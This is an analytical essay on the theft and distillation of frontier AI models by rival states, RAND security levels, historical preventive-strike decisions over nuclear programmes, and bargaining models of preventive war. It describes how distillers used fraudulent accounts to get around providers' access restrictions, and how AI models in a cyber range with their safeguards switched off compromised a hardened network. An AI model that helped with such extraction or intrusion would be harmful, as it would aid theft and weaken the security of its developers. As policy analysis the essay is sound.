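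Distillation copies a model's abilities without a break-in. The copier asks the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes this as a common and legitimate way for companies to make smaller versions of their own models, but also as a way for competitors to acquire abilities for a fraction of the time and cost. The copier gets only the abilities that show up in the answers, and these go out of date as fast as the model they came from. It also needs a capable model to train, and must keep finding new ways to access the original model as the provider closes its accounts.

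### How well AI companies can keep states out

RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts to define five security levels. Each is a set of precautions that should stop an attacker with roughly the resources shown here.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker making an opportunistic attempt | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
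| 3 | Criminal syndicate, or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

An insider has far less money than a criminal syndicate but starts with access. RAND was cautious about level 5, saying only that a company at that level could "plausibly" claim to stop most attacks. Such attacks are cheap for a government that fears for its survival. A level 4 operation costs about an eighth of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train, and the most capable states can each carry out more than 100 of them a year.

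Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, report a general belief among outsiders that AI companies are at RAND's security levels 2 to 3, and conclude that the companies can't currently prevent theft by states. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, says that such information isn't public, and that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops. A company that allowed this wouldn't meet even level 2, which requires companies to keep weights only on servers.

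Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same five levels to training methods. They think most leading developers may already follow many of the practices in the first two, and that a company could probably reach level 3 without changing radically. Levels 4 and 5 would change how researchers live as well as work, with precautions such as shielded rooms, limits on foreign travel, a ban on working from home and perhaps living quarters on site. Some of this might need government help, and building the facilities and vetting the staff could take years. Most of the experts from the intelligence world thought the physical measures essential against states, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted that they justified the cost.

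If the leading state needs three years to secure its laboratories, theft will be comparatively easy for its rival during that time. The rival's submarines and mobile launchers may still be able to protect it during those same years, so a government that intends to steal has good reason to start early.

### Proven leaks and alleged copying

Few thefts of frontier models are publicly known. Citing press reports about Meta's Llama in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, RAND counted at least one leading model, and perhaps two, that had leaked irretrievably. It doesn't attribute either leak to a state. The lack of a proven state theft is only weak evidence that none has happened, since many national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

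Accusations of distillation are far more common. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had made more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could easily make that many, so a single account might not have looked suspicious. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

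The alleged scale then grew. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a news report. At the end of September, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

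The NSA, CISA and FBI allege in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction, a weaker charge than ordering it.

The agencies give too little support for their further claim that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the American disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector. Billions of tokens are also few compared with the trillions on which developers train a modern model. Copied answers could matter a great deal in the later stages of training, when a model learns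 to reason and carry out tasks, but they couldn't replace the rest of its training. Still, tighter American safeguards helped delay Z.AI's next model, so the copying probably had some value.

Some of the dates in the advisory are also inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1 first appeared. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models. They have better support for calling DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, DeepSeek itself said that the figure left out earlier research and experiments.

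The agencies say Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If so, Kimi K3 shows that copying can produce uneven results. The model did much better on the benchmarks Moonshot chose than in the British and American hacking tests. One possible reason is that American companies train their models to refuse many hacking requests, which leaves a copier with fewer useful answers to learn from.

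Chinese commentators reject the accusations. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian calls distillation a widely used technique and accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. His argument answers the complaint about the technique but not the one about fraudulent accounts. Alibaba hadn't replied to the newspaper's request for comment when the article appeared. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that in September China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. The accusations are still only allegations, although several companies and agencies have now made similar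 ones.

### A stolen model with a tenth of the chips

Suppose the leading state has enough chips to run a million copies of its best model at once. The threatened state has a tenth as many chips, and it steals the weights. Each copy it runs is as good as any of its rival's, and can find the same flaw in a program or design the same decoy, but it can run only 100,000 of them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect a state's power to depend on both how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run that AI.

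The effect of running fewer copies depends on the job. Searching a continent's satellite pictures for missile trucks might take a million copies one day, while the thief, with fewer copies, would need ten days. If checking an early-warning system's software takes only 1,000 copies, which both states can run, they would finish at the same time.

The thief's copies also start to fall behind as soon as the leader improves its model. The table assumes that the leader's capability doubles every four months, and that the ratio of chips and the number of chips each copy needs stay the same. In the third column, the thief improves the stolen model at half the leader's pace.

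| Months after the theft | Leader's advantage in quality if the thief only runs the copy | Leader's advantage in quality if the thief improves it | Leader's advantage in number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | 10 times |
| 4 | 2 times | 1.4 times | 10 times |
| 8 | 4 times | 2 times | 10 times |
| 12 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 10 times |

A thief that takes three months to get the model running is behind by a factor of about 1.7 on the first day of use.

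Improving the model takes chips away from other work. If the thief uses half of its chips for experiments, it has only 50,000 copies left to work on its weapons and defences. Although the stolen model can do some of the research, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that AI may also supply the expertise to run a stolen model, AI can't supply the chips the thief lacks.

The thief could instead steal repeatedly. If it took the newest model every six months, it would never be more than about 2.8 times behind, even if it made no improvements of its own. But if AI automated its own research and capability doubled every month, the thief would fall 64 times behind between thefts. It would then need an agent or a hidden way in that it could use almost continuously, and each use would add to the risk of discovery.

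### Whether stronger AI helps thieves or defenders

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider it unknown whether AI-assisted cyberattack or defence has the advantage. Some of the strongest recent evidence that attack does comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). The two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. The institute had hardened the network and hadn't planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never compromised the network.

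The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. A state with stolen weights could probably remove the safeguards too, but a real AI company would have people and software watching for intruders. The thief would also have to move terabytes of weights out of the building, or off the network, without anyone noticing.

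A defender can afford the same models. At $168 per attempt, 1,000 attacks on a replica of its own network would cost a company $168,000, about a sixth of what RAND's level 3 attacker can spend. The company could then fix the flaws it found. Companies in the leading state also get the best models four to eight months before their rivals, and can use that time to look for flaws that nobody else's AI can yet find. This head start helps little if the repairs take longer than the lag. It disappears if someone steals the model, so one theft could make the next one easier.

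AI can do less to stop people from talking. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered human sources the most serious threat to training methods, including employees who let something slip at a conference or a party. A company's AI tools can also cause leaks. For example, a coding assistant that can read all the company's code might reveal a secret method to an employee who isn't supposed to know it. Stronger AI will probably do more to protect weights, which a company can keep on a limited number of guarded servers, than methods that researchers carry in their heads.

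### What theft does to stability

A state that is behind in AI can narrow the gap by stealing the leader's models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, like Delaney, doubt that any single advance in AI would be decisive. A state might need to be far ahead to gain a decisive advantage, for instance at level 30 of an imaginary scale while its rivals were at level 15. Such a gap is unlikely to open if a rival can keep stealing the best model and has the skill to use and improve it. The rival then has less reason to attack early out of fear, and the leading state has less to gain from racing.

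Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the second point with scores that only rank the outcomes. If both states hold back, each gets 3. A state that races alone gets 4 before theft and sabotage are considered, but only 3 afterward, because they make a decisive lead less likely. Racing then no longer beats restraint when the other state holds back. If the other state races, however, racing still scores 1 and holding back scores 0, so a state does at least as well by racing whatever its rival does. In this example, the risk of theft weakens the case for racing but doesn't make restraint the better choice. To show that restraint is better, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum need their further argument that one state's racing makes the other more likely to race.

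The leading state may also react to theft in ways that make war more likely. If it expects its rival to steal its newest model within six months, it has only six months to use an ability nobody else has. It might deploy the model before testing it properly, or feel pressure to exploit a flaw in its rival's command links while it still can. It might move its research to isolated sites, where the rival could no longer judge how fast it was progressing and might assume the worst. It could also retaliate by cutting off the thief's supply of chips or sabotaging its data centres.

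Secret theft also makes it harder for either side to judge its relative strength. Rendall and colleagues point out that states can't count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked it. Both governments could then go to war expecting to win.

Suppose the threatened state has secretly stolen the leading model and used it to repair its command software. Its leaders feel safer and refuse a demand they would have accepted a year earlier. Unaware of the theft, the leading state still believes it is eight months ahead and expects them to give way. The threatened state could correct this mistake by revealing the theft, but its rival would then look for the security flaw that allowed it and fix it.

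A state that steals AI can also be overconfident. The three US agencies advise AI companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include deliberate misinformation among the precautions for level 4. A state that trained its model on altered answers, or copied a method that didn't work, could wrongly believe it had caught up. If it then relied on that model to decide where to hide its missile launchers, it might not discover the mistake until an attack had begun.

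## What earlier states did with time bought by deterrence

The Soviet Union, China and North Korea each built nuclear weapons while a stronger opponent considered attacking them. None of them had a nuclear deterrent when it started, so they relied mainly on the opponent's doubts about whether an attack would work and on conventional forces that could hurt the opponent's allies. Iraq had much less protection, and Israel bombed its reactor.

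### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. For those four years, only the United States had nuclear weapons, but it didn't have many. It had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and about 50 in mid-1948, all of them unassembled. A team of 39 needed more than two days to assemble one, and only about 30 aircraft could carry them.

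Western planners expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Western Europe if war broke out. In May 1949 a committee under the American general Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but not to force a surrender or stop the Soviet army's advance. The Soviet Union could therefore deter the United States without an atomic bomb of its own, by threatening to invade Western Europe.

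Stalin used the time to build a bomb as fast as he could. In August 1945 he put Lavrenty Beria, who had long run the secret police, in charge of an emergency programme. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had already given Soviet agents a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviet bomb of 1949 was a copy of it. Soviet physicists had a better design of their own, about half the weight and roughly twice as powerful, but a design that had already worked was safer for people who had to answer to Beria. They tested their own design in 1951.

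Historians usually credit the spies with saving one to three years. David Holloway thought in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them, and a US congressional committee concluded in 1951 that they had saved at least 18 months. The spies didn't save more time because the programme was short of uranium, which they couldn't supply. The reactor that made plutonium for the first bomb started up only in June 1948. Soviet teams found about 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in defeated Germany, which may have saved almost as much time as some of the espionage. A state that steals AI training methods but lacks chips is in a similar position.

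Some people wanted the United States to act before its atomic monopoly ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. The government never adopted these ideas. NSC-68, the 1950 policy paper that called for a huge military build-up, rejected preventive war because it probably wouldn't make the Soviet Union give in and because many Americans would find it repugnant. President Truman told the country, "We do not believe in aggressive or preventive war." That September the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, Orvil Anderson, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases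 in a week.

American officials also misjudged how long the Soviet Union would take to build a bomb. Groves had predicted that it might need 20 years. In the summer of 1949, weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. A government that relied on the CIA's estimate and planned to strike a year before the first Soviet bomb would have struck in mid-1952, about three years after the test.

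The shortage of American bombs helps to explain why the United States held back in 1947, but not why it still held back in 1953. By then the United States had more than 1,000 nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union had perhaps 120 and few aircraft that could reach American cities. Officials in the Eisenhower administration discussed whether to force a confrontation while this advantage lasted, and decided against it in 1954. The Soviet Union could still retaliate against Western Europe, and the moral objection remained.

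### China's bomb and the American plans to stop it

Mao Zedong ordered a full-scale nuclear programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan. The Soviet Union helped at first, but its support began to collapse in 1959, before it had delivered a promised sample bomb. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the American response from declassified documents. President Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be intolerable. An official later recalled him wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities, since there were only a couple of them.

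In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, listed ways to put pressure on China, including propaganda, sabotage, a blockade, air raids, a South Korean invasion of North Korea and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. Yet General Curtis LeMay, one of the most aggressive American commanders of the period, called overt force unrealistic in his covering note. He warned that China might retaliate and the conflict might escalate if the United States acted alone. The chiefs' report suggested that Soviet cooperation could decide whether China escalated or quickly gave in.

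Kennedy's advisers approached the Soviet Union twice that year. In May McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, who wouldn't discuss it. In July the envoy Averell Harriman tried Nikita Khrushchev, who replied that a bomb would make China more restrained. The Americans then talked to Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, who proposed a commando raid. CIA officials told him it was feasible. Kennedy doubted that 300 to 500 men could fly as far as the plant at Baotou without losing their aircraft, and said he didn't want another operation based on hope, like the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961.

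Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, finished the first detailed civilian study of an attack on China's nuclear plants in April 1964. He concluded that bombing would take a great many flights, might miss plants the United States hadn't found, and could provoke China to retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He estimated that it would delay China's nuclear programme by perhaps four or five years, and that China would then probably rebuild underground, behind stronger air defences.

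Johnson also doubted that preventing the bomb was worth such a risk. In an earlier study he had argued that a Chinese bomb wouldn't change the real balance of power in Asia, because American forces could devastate China while China couldn't reach the United States. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records, a State Department study of October 1963 described the bomb's "direct military value" to China as deterring attacks on its territory.

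Others found even a small arsenal more worrying. Jaeger and Weiner (1963), in *Military Aspects of a Study of the Implications of a Communist Chinese Nuclear Capability*, warned that such an arsenal could create political pressure on the United States to limit its response in a conflict. George Rathjens, an arms control official, objected to Johnson's studies, arguing that losing two or three top cities would hurt the United States far more than the same loss would hurt China.

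On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided to let China test a bomb rather than attack without provocation. They left open the options of attacking if war broke out for other reasons and of approaching Moscow once more. The Soviet ambassador again showed no interest. When a senior CIA official raised the idea of action that month, White House staff told him to keep his mouth shut. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

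Burr and Richelson think the Soviet refusal effectively settled the question. But Johnson was also campaigning as the peace candidate and wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam. The documents don't show which reason mattered most, or whether Kennedy would have made the same choice.

An attack might well have hit the wrong target. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, as every other country's had, and they mistook a fuel plant at Baotou, which made uranium compounds, for a plutonium reactor. They thought the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was far from complete, but it had produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964. By August China had assembled its test bomb, while the CIA was still forecasting no test before the end of the year. A commando raid that destroyed everything at Baotou that month would not have stopped the October test.

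### China's long wait for a force that could survive

One successful test didn't give China a secure second strike. It didn't field a missile able to reach the continental United States until 1981, and it first launched a missile from a submarine at about the same time. After the test, American officials made the opposite mistake and overestimated China's progress. In 1965 the US Navy expected China to have a missile-carrying submarine within a few years, and Navy officials proposed sinking it on its maiden voyage.

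After 1964, the most serious threat to China came from the Soviet Union, its former ally. In 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border, and in August Moscow threatened to attack China's nuclear sites. Burr and Richelson say it is still unclear whether Moscow meant it. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb and had an enormous army and a few weapons it might have used against Soviet territory. Soviet planners couldn't have been sure of destroying every weapon, and Soviet troops would have had to fight the Chinese army afterwards. The two governments opened border talks that autumn.

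China thus went at least 17 years unable to hit cities in the continental United States, and for long after that its retaliation was, in Wu's models, "far from assured". It could build slowly because, although American satellites were getting better, nobody was inventing a new way to find Chinese missiles every few months.

### North Korea's guns

Seoul lies about 50 kilometres from the North Korean border, within range of some of the North's heaviest guns and rocket launchers. In the spring of 1994 North Korea began unloading fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon. The fuel contained enough plutonium for about five bombs. The Pentagon prepared a plan to destroy the site from the air, and William Perry, the defence secretary, was confident that it would work. But American commanders estimated that a war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops in its first three months,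 not counting civilians.

Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June 1994, and that October North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and new reactors. The agreement broke down in 2002. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006, 12 years after the crisis, and in 2017 it tested missiles that could probably reach the United States.

The guns explain only part of this delay. For eight of the 12 years, the agreement gave Washington a good reason not to attack. An attack also couldn't have destroyed the plutonium that North Korea had already separated and hidden, which the CIA thought might be enough for one or two bombs. Analysts still argue about how much damage the guns could do, since many can't reach Seoul and the allies would start destroying those that can. In 1994, though, nobody could promise the president that the allies would destroy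 the guns in time, so North Korea was able to deter the United States with old technology by threatening a nearby ally.

Iran depended partly on a similar threat and lost much of it. Hezbollah, its ally in Lebanon, had a large arsenal of rockets aimed at Israel. Israel badly weakened Hezbollah in the autumn of 2024 and damaged Iran's air defences that October. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. An attack had become much less dangerous for Israel by then, though other things had changed too, including Iran's stock of enriched uranium and the government in Washington.

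### Israel's strike on Iraq

Iraq had no comparable way to punish Israel in 1981, and it was already at war with Iran. On 7 June, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating, and all the aircraft returned.

The strike's defenders point out that Iraq never obtained a nuclear weapon. Critics, including the political scientist Dan Reiter, reply that Osirak was a poor route to one, because French technicians and international inspectors would probably have noticed if Iraq had used it to make plutonium for weapons. After the raid, Saddam Hussein started a much bigger secret programme to enrich uranium. One former Iraqi scientist said its staff grew from about 400 to 7,000.

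Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, supports part of each argument. It finds that the attack led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme, but also forced it onto a slower and more difficult technical path. Ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme. Without that war, Israel's success might look much more temporary.

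A strike can destroy its target and still bring the bomb closer. Suppose a country working at a relaxed pace is eight years from a bomb, and an attack destroys work that would take four years to repeat. At the old pace, the bomb would now take 12 years. But if the frightened government works twice as fast, it takes six, two years sooner than without the attack. Iraq's new programme was too inefficient to speed up the bomb in this way. As far as anyone knows, Syria didn't try to after Israel destroyed a reactor there in 2007. The effect of a strike depends on what the government wanted beforehand and on whether it can rebuild in secret.

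### Do states exploit temporary advantages?

Hendrycks and colleagues cite Russell's proposal and the American deliberations over China when they warn that fear of a rival's AI could lead to preventive action. The United States didn't attack in either case, so the cases are good evidence that governments consider preventive attacks but weak evidence that they carry them out.

Lebow's *Windows of Opportunity* (1984) asked whether states attack when they have a temporary advantage. Many Americans then feared that the Soviet Union's lead in large missiles gave it such an advantage, but Lebow doubted that an advantage was enough to make leaders attack. Germany, for example, passed up an opportunity in 1905, when Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution, so it could hardly have helped its ally France. Germany went to war in 1914 against a stronger Russia, partly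 because its generals feared that Russia would be stronger still by 1917.

Lebow later assembled a data set of wars since 1648, and in *The Past and Future of War* he finds that rising and dominant powers fought far more often over standing than over security or material interests. He finds no support for power-transition theory, which predicts war when a rising state catches up with the leading one. But leaders often have several motives and hide some of them, so identifying the main one requires difficult judgements. A data set of wars also leaves out the opportunities for war that states passed up. Other scholars, such as Dale Copeland and Stephen Van Evera, give more weight to fear of decline, and both the outbreak of war in 1914 and Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 are hard to explain without it.

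Research on nuclear programmes is closer to the AI case. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010) found that, between 1941 and 2000, states were more likely to attack, or seriously consider attacking, another country's nuclear facilities when the two countries had fought before, when the country building the bomb was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign-policy interests. Rachel Whitlark emphasises individual leaders' beliefs about what nuclear weapons do. The contrast between Kennedy and Johnson supports this view, since they faced the same Chinese programme with several of the same advisers, and Kennedy was far more alarmed. However, with only two presidents to compare, it is hard to separate the effect of their beliefs from the effects of the election and the war in Vietnam.

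Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge that war over AI that matches human abilities is unlikely, but think a state would be more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on such AI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The obvious historical test of the motive to keep a monopoly is the United States after 1945, which let its nuclear monopoly end without a war. But the United States knew that the Soviet Union would need years to build a large arsenal, whereas a state with a monopoly on very advanced AI might expect its rival to catch up much faster.

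### How far the history applies to AI

An OpenAI paper on international security suggests that the early Cold War may be the closest historical parallel to AI. The restraint of those years is encouraging, but governments then had much more time to think. Bundy told the CIA in January 1963 that China's bomb was one of the president's two chief concerns, and President Johnson made his decision 20 months later. Chinese AI models trail American ones by roughly four to eight months. A government that deliberated for 20 months about a rival's AI lead would be deciding about models that were long out of date. If it hurried, it might act before anyone had written a study like Robert Johnson's, which arrived 15 months after Kennedy began pressing for action.

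Facilities are easier to see today, but the work inside them is not. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would probably be too large to keep secret, and they are probably right about its data centres and power supply. But American analysts misjudged what the plant at Baotou was making even after a U-2 spy plane photographed it in March 1963. Similarly, a picture of a data centre can't show whether its chips are serving ordinary customers or training a model that finds submarines.

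In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period of ambiguity before very advanced AI arrives, when states can't tell what their rivals can do. In 1964 ambiguity encouraged caution, because the United States couldn't be sure it had found all the targets. But American leaders had no reason to think its first bomb would let China disarm the United States. If they had thought so, the same uncertainty might have been an argument for attacking sooner.

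An attacker would also have far more to destroy in an AI programme than in an early nuclear one. Kennedy spoke of a couple of Chinese facilities, and Israel needed to hit one reactor. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could destroy the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without nuclear weapons. He adds that AI has no obvious threshold at which to attack. A nuclear programme has several, such as fuelling a reactor or testing a bomb, and Israel struck Osirak before Iraq could fuel it.

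The comparison is even weaker because AI models can be copied. After Fuchs delivered the design, the Soviet Union needed four more years to make the plutonium and build the bomb. Stolen model weights can be useful within weeks if the thief has enough chips. A copy stored elsewhere would also survive an attack on the data centre that trained the model, whereas Iraq could not back up its reactor. An attacker could still gain time by destroying chips and the factories that make them.

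The weaker state may prefer that nobody attacks. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same collection as Kreps, suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans reach advanced AI first and expecting to make better use of it. For such a state, bombing American laboratories would destroy the research it hoped to steal. The Soviet Union also followed the United States quickly in developing nuclear weapons, though it had not chosen to come second.

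Governments ran all the nuclear programmes described here, but Delaney notes that private companies make many of the key American decisions about AI. This affects how alarmed a rival should be, because Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could control and use an advanced system built by a private laboratory. Private control also makes a bargain harder. North Korea's government could agree to shut down its own reactor, but the American government would need legal authority over several companies before it could promise a similar freeze.

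Attacking is much riskier now because today's leading rivals already have nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had none in 1948, nor did China in early 1964 or Iraq in 1981. The 1969 confrontation between the Soviet Union and China is closer to today's situation because both sides had them. The Soviet Union was stronger and made threats, but it didn't attack. This gives some reason to expect restraint between the United States and China, whose arsenals are now far larger than China's was then.

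But the earlier states were working towards a deterrent they didn't yet have. The danger shrank once the Soviet Union or China could retaliate, and hiding old missiles in new places was enough to keep it small for decades. A state threatened by its rival's AI already has a deterrent but has to keep repairing it, and there is no event like a first nuclear test after which it can know that the worst is over.

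## When a changing AI lead makes an early attack attractive

Either state may be tempted to attack early, depending on whether the lead in AI is shrinking or growing. If the threatened state is catching up, the leading state may want to use its advantage before it disappears. If the lead is growing, the threatened state may want to attack while it still can. Both would be preventive attacks, which aim to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, rather than pre-emptive attacks, which respond to an attack that seems imminent.

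Both temptations can exist at once, because governments may disagree about which way the lead is moving. American officials might conclude that their advantage is vanishing because Chinese models are a few months behind their own, while Chinese officials might look at American data centres and believe they will never catch up.

### Why neither side can simply promise restraint

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. One is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to bluff about it. The other is a commitment problem, because no court or police force can hold a state to a promise about how it will use its power later. He thought a third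 reason, that some prizes can't be divided, was weaker because states usually bargain over several issues and can trade one for another.

On this view, unequal growth can lead to preventive war only when the rising state cannot make a binding promise to keep the present settlement. If it could, its neighbours would have little to fear from its growth.

If the United States promised never to use AI to disarm China, the president might mean it, but a later president could break the promise once the satellites and interceptors were ready. By then, China could do little about it. A Chinese promise not to take advantage of catching up would have the same weakness. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two reasons to AI and argues that both, especially the commitment problem, contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

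*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why the rising state may be unable to prevent an attack by offering concessions. It must give its temporarily stronger rival at least as much as the rival could gain by fighting. If it can't hand over that much now, it has to promise the rest for later, when it will be strong enough to break that promise. The rival foresees this and attacks while it is still stronger.

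Some concessions make the problem worse. Powell finds the same mechanism when states bargain over things that affect their future power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis or the Golan Heights in 1967. Advanced chips also affect future power. If the United States supplied them to reassure China, they would help China catch up and give Americans a new reason to worry.

AI might eventually help with the commitment problem. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might let countries make binding commitments, perhaps by building limits into weapons software that both sides could inspect. Each side would still need to know that the weapons were running the software it had inspected. Rendall and colleagues also expect binding commitments to create openings for coercion, since a state could use them to bind itself to carrying out a threat.

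### When no bargain can prevent a war

A two-period version of Powell's argument gives a condition for war. In each period, two states divide something worth 1, such as territory or influence. The declining state would win a war with probability *p*₁ now and *p*₂ later, and the winner keeps everything from then on. War reduces the declining state's payoff by *c*D and its rival's by *c*R. The discount factor, *δ*, is how much the declining state values the second period relative to the first.

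If the declining state fights now, it expects *p*₁(1 + *δ*) − *c*D. The best that peace can give it is the whole of the first period, plus whatever its rival would concede in the second. The rival, stronger by then, would rather fight than leave it more than *p*₂ + *c*R. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + *δ*(*p*₂ + *c*R), and war pays when

*δ*(*p*₁ − *p*₂) > 1 − *p*₁ + *c*D + *δc*R

The left side is what the declining state loses by waiting. On the right, 1 − *p*₁ is the most the rival can offer today beyond what the declining state would expect from fighting, and the other terms are the costs of war.

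Suppose *δ* is 0.9, the declining state's chance of victory falls from 0.9 to 0.4, and each side loses 0.05 by fighting. The left side is 0.45 and the right side is 0.195, so the declining state does better by fighting. War is worth 1.66 to it, 0.255 more than the 1.405 it would get from the best possible peace.

Powell's test is whether there is enough to give each side what it could secure by force. Here the declining state can secure 1.66 by fighting now, and its rival can secure 0.495 by fighting later (0.9 × 0.55). Together they need 2.155, but the two periods are worth only 1.9. The shortfall is 0.255, the same as under the two-period condition.

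The two-period version leaves out one feature of the original, which treats the benefits as a continuing flow. If the winner keeps the prize indefinitely, the left side grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *δ*), from 0.45 to 4.5. This matters for AI because a decisive strategic advantage lasts by definition. When the prize lasts, a slower decline can also cause war. A fall of 0.1 in the chance of victory isn't enough in the two-period version, but a fall of 0.1 per period is more than enough with a lasting prize, and only a fall of about 0.02 or less per period would be safe.

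The condition also suggests that the leading state will usually be more tempted to attack than the threatened one, even when both face the same fall in their chance of victory. If a leading state's chance drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the two sides of the condition are 0.36 and 0.195, so it fights. If a threatened state's chance drops from 0.5 to 0.1, they are 0.36 and 0.595, and it doesn't fight, because it would gain less from fighting and its rival can offer it more for peace.

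This difference disappears if the prize lasts indefinitely or if the threatened state regards domination as a disaster in itself. Suppose that being at a rival's mercy in the second period lowers the state's payoff by 1, on top of whatever the rival takes. The state is certain to suffer this loss if it waits, but has only a 50% chance of suffering it if it fights. Fighting is then better than waiting by 0.215, even in the two-period version.

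Pre-emptive war follows the same logic over a much shorter time. Powell's point, as Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain it, is that a state in a crisis can strike first or let the advantage pass to its opponent, which amounts to a large, rapid shift in power. If striking first gives it a 90 per cent chance of victory and being struck first leaves it with 10 per cent, its chance of victory could fall by 80 percentage points within an hour. AI that makes disarming strikes more effective could therefore make crises more dangerous even between states whose overall strength isn't changing.

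### What a second strike does to the calculation

Suppose the attack also has a chance *r* of bringing nuclear retaliation, which would inflict a loss of *N* on the attacker. In the first example, the attacker then gains from war only while *rN* is less than 0.255. If *N* is 1, as much as everything in dispute in one period, the attacker no longer gains once the chance of retaliation rises above roughly 25 per cent. If *N* is 10, the limit is roughly 2.5 per cent.

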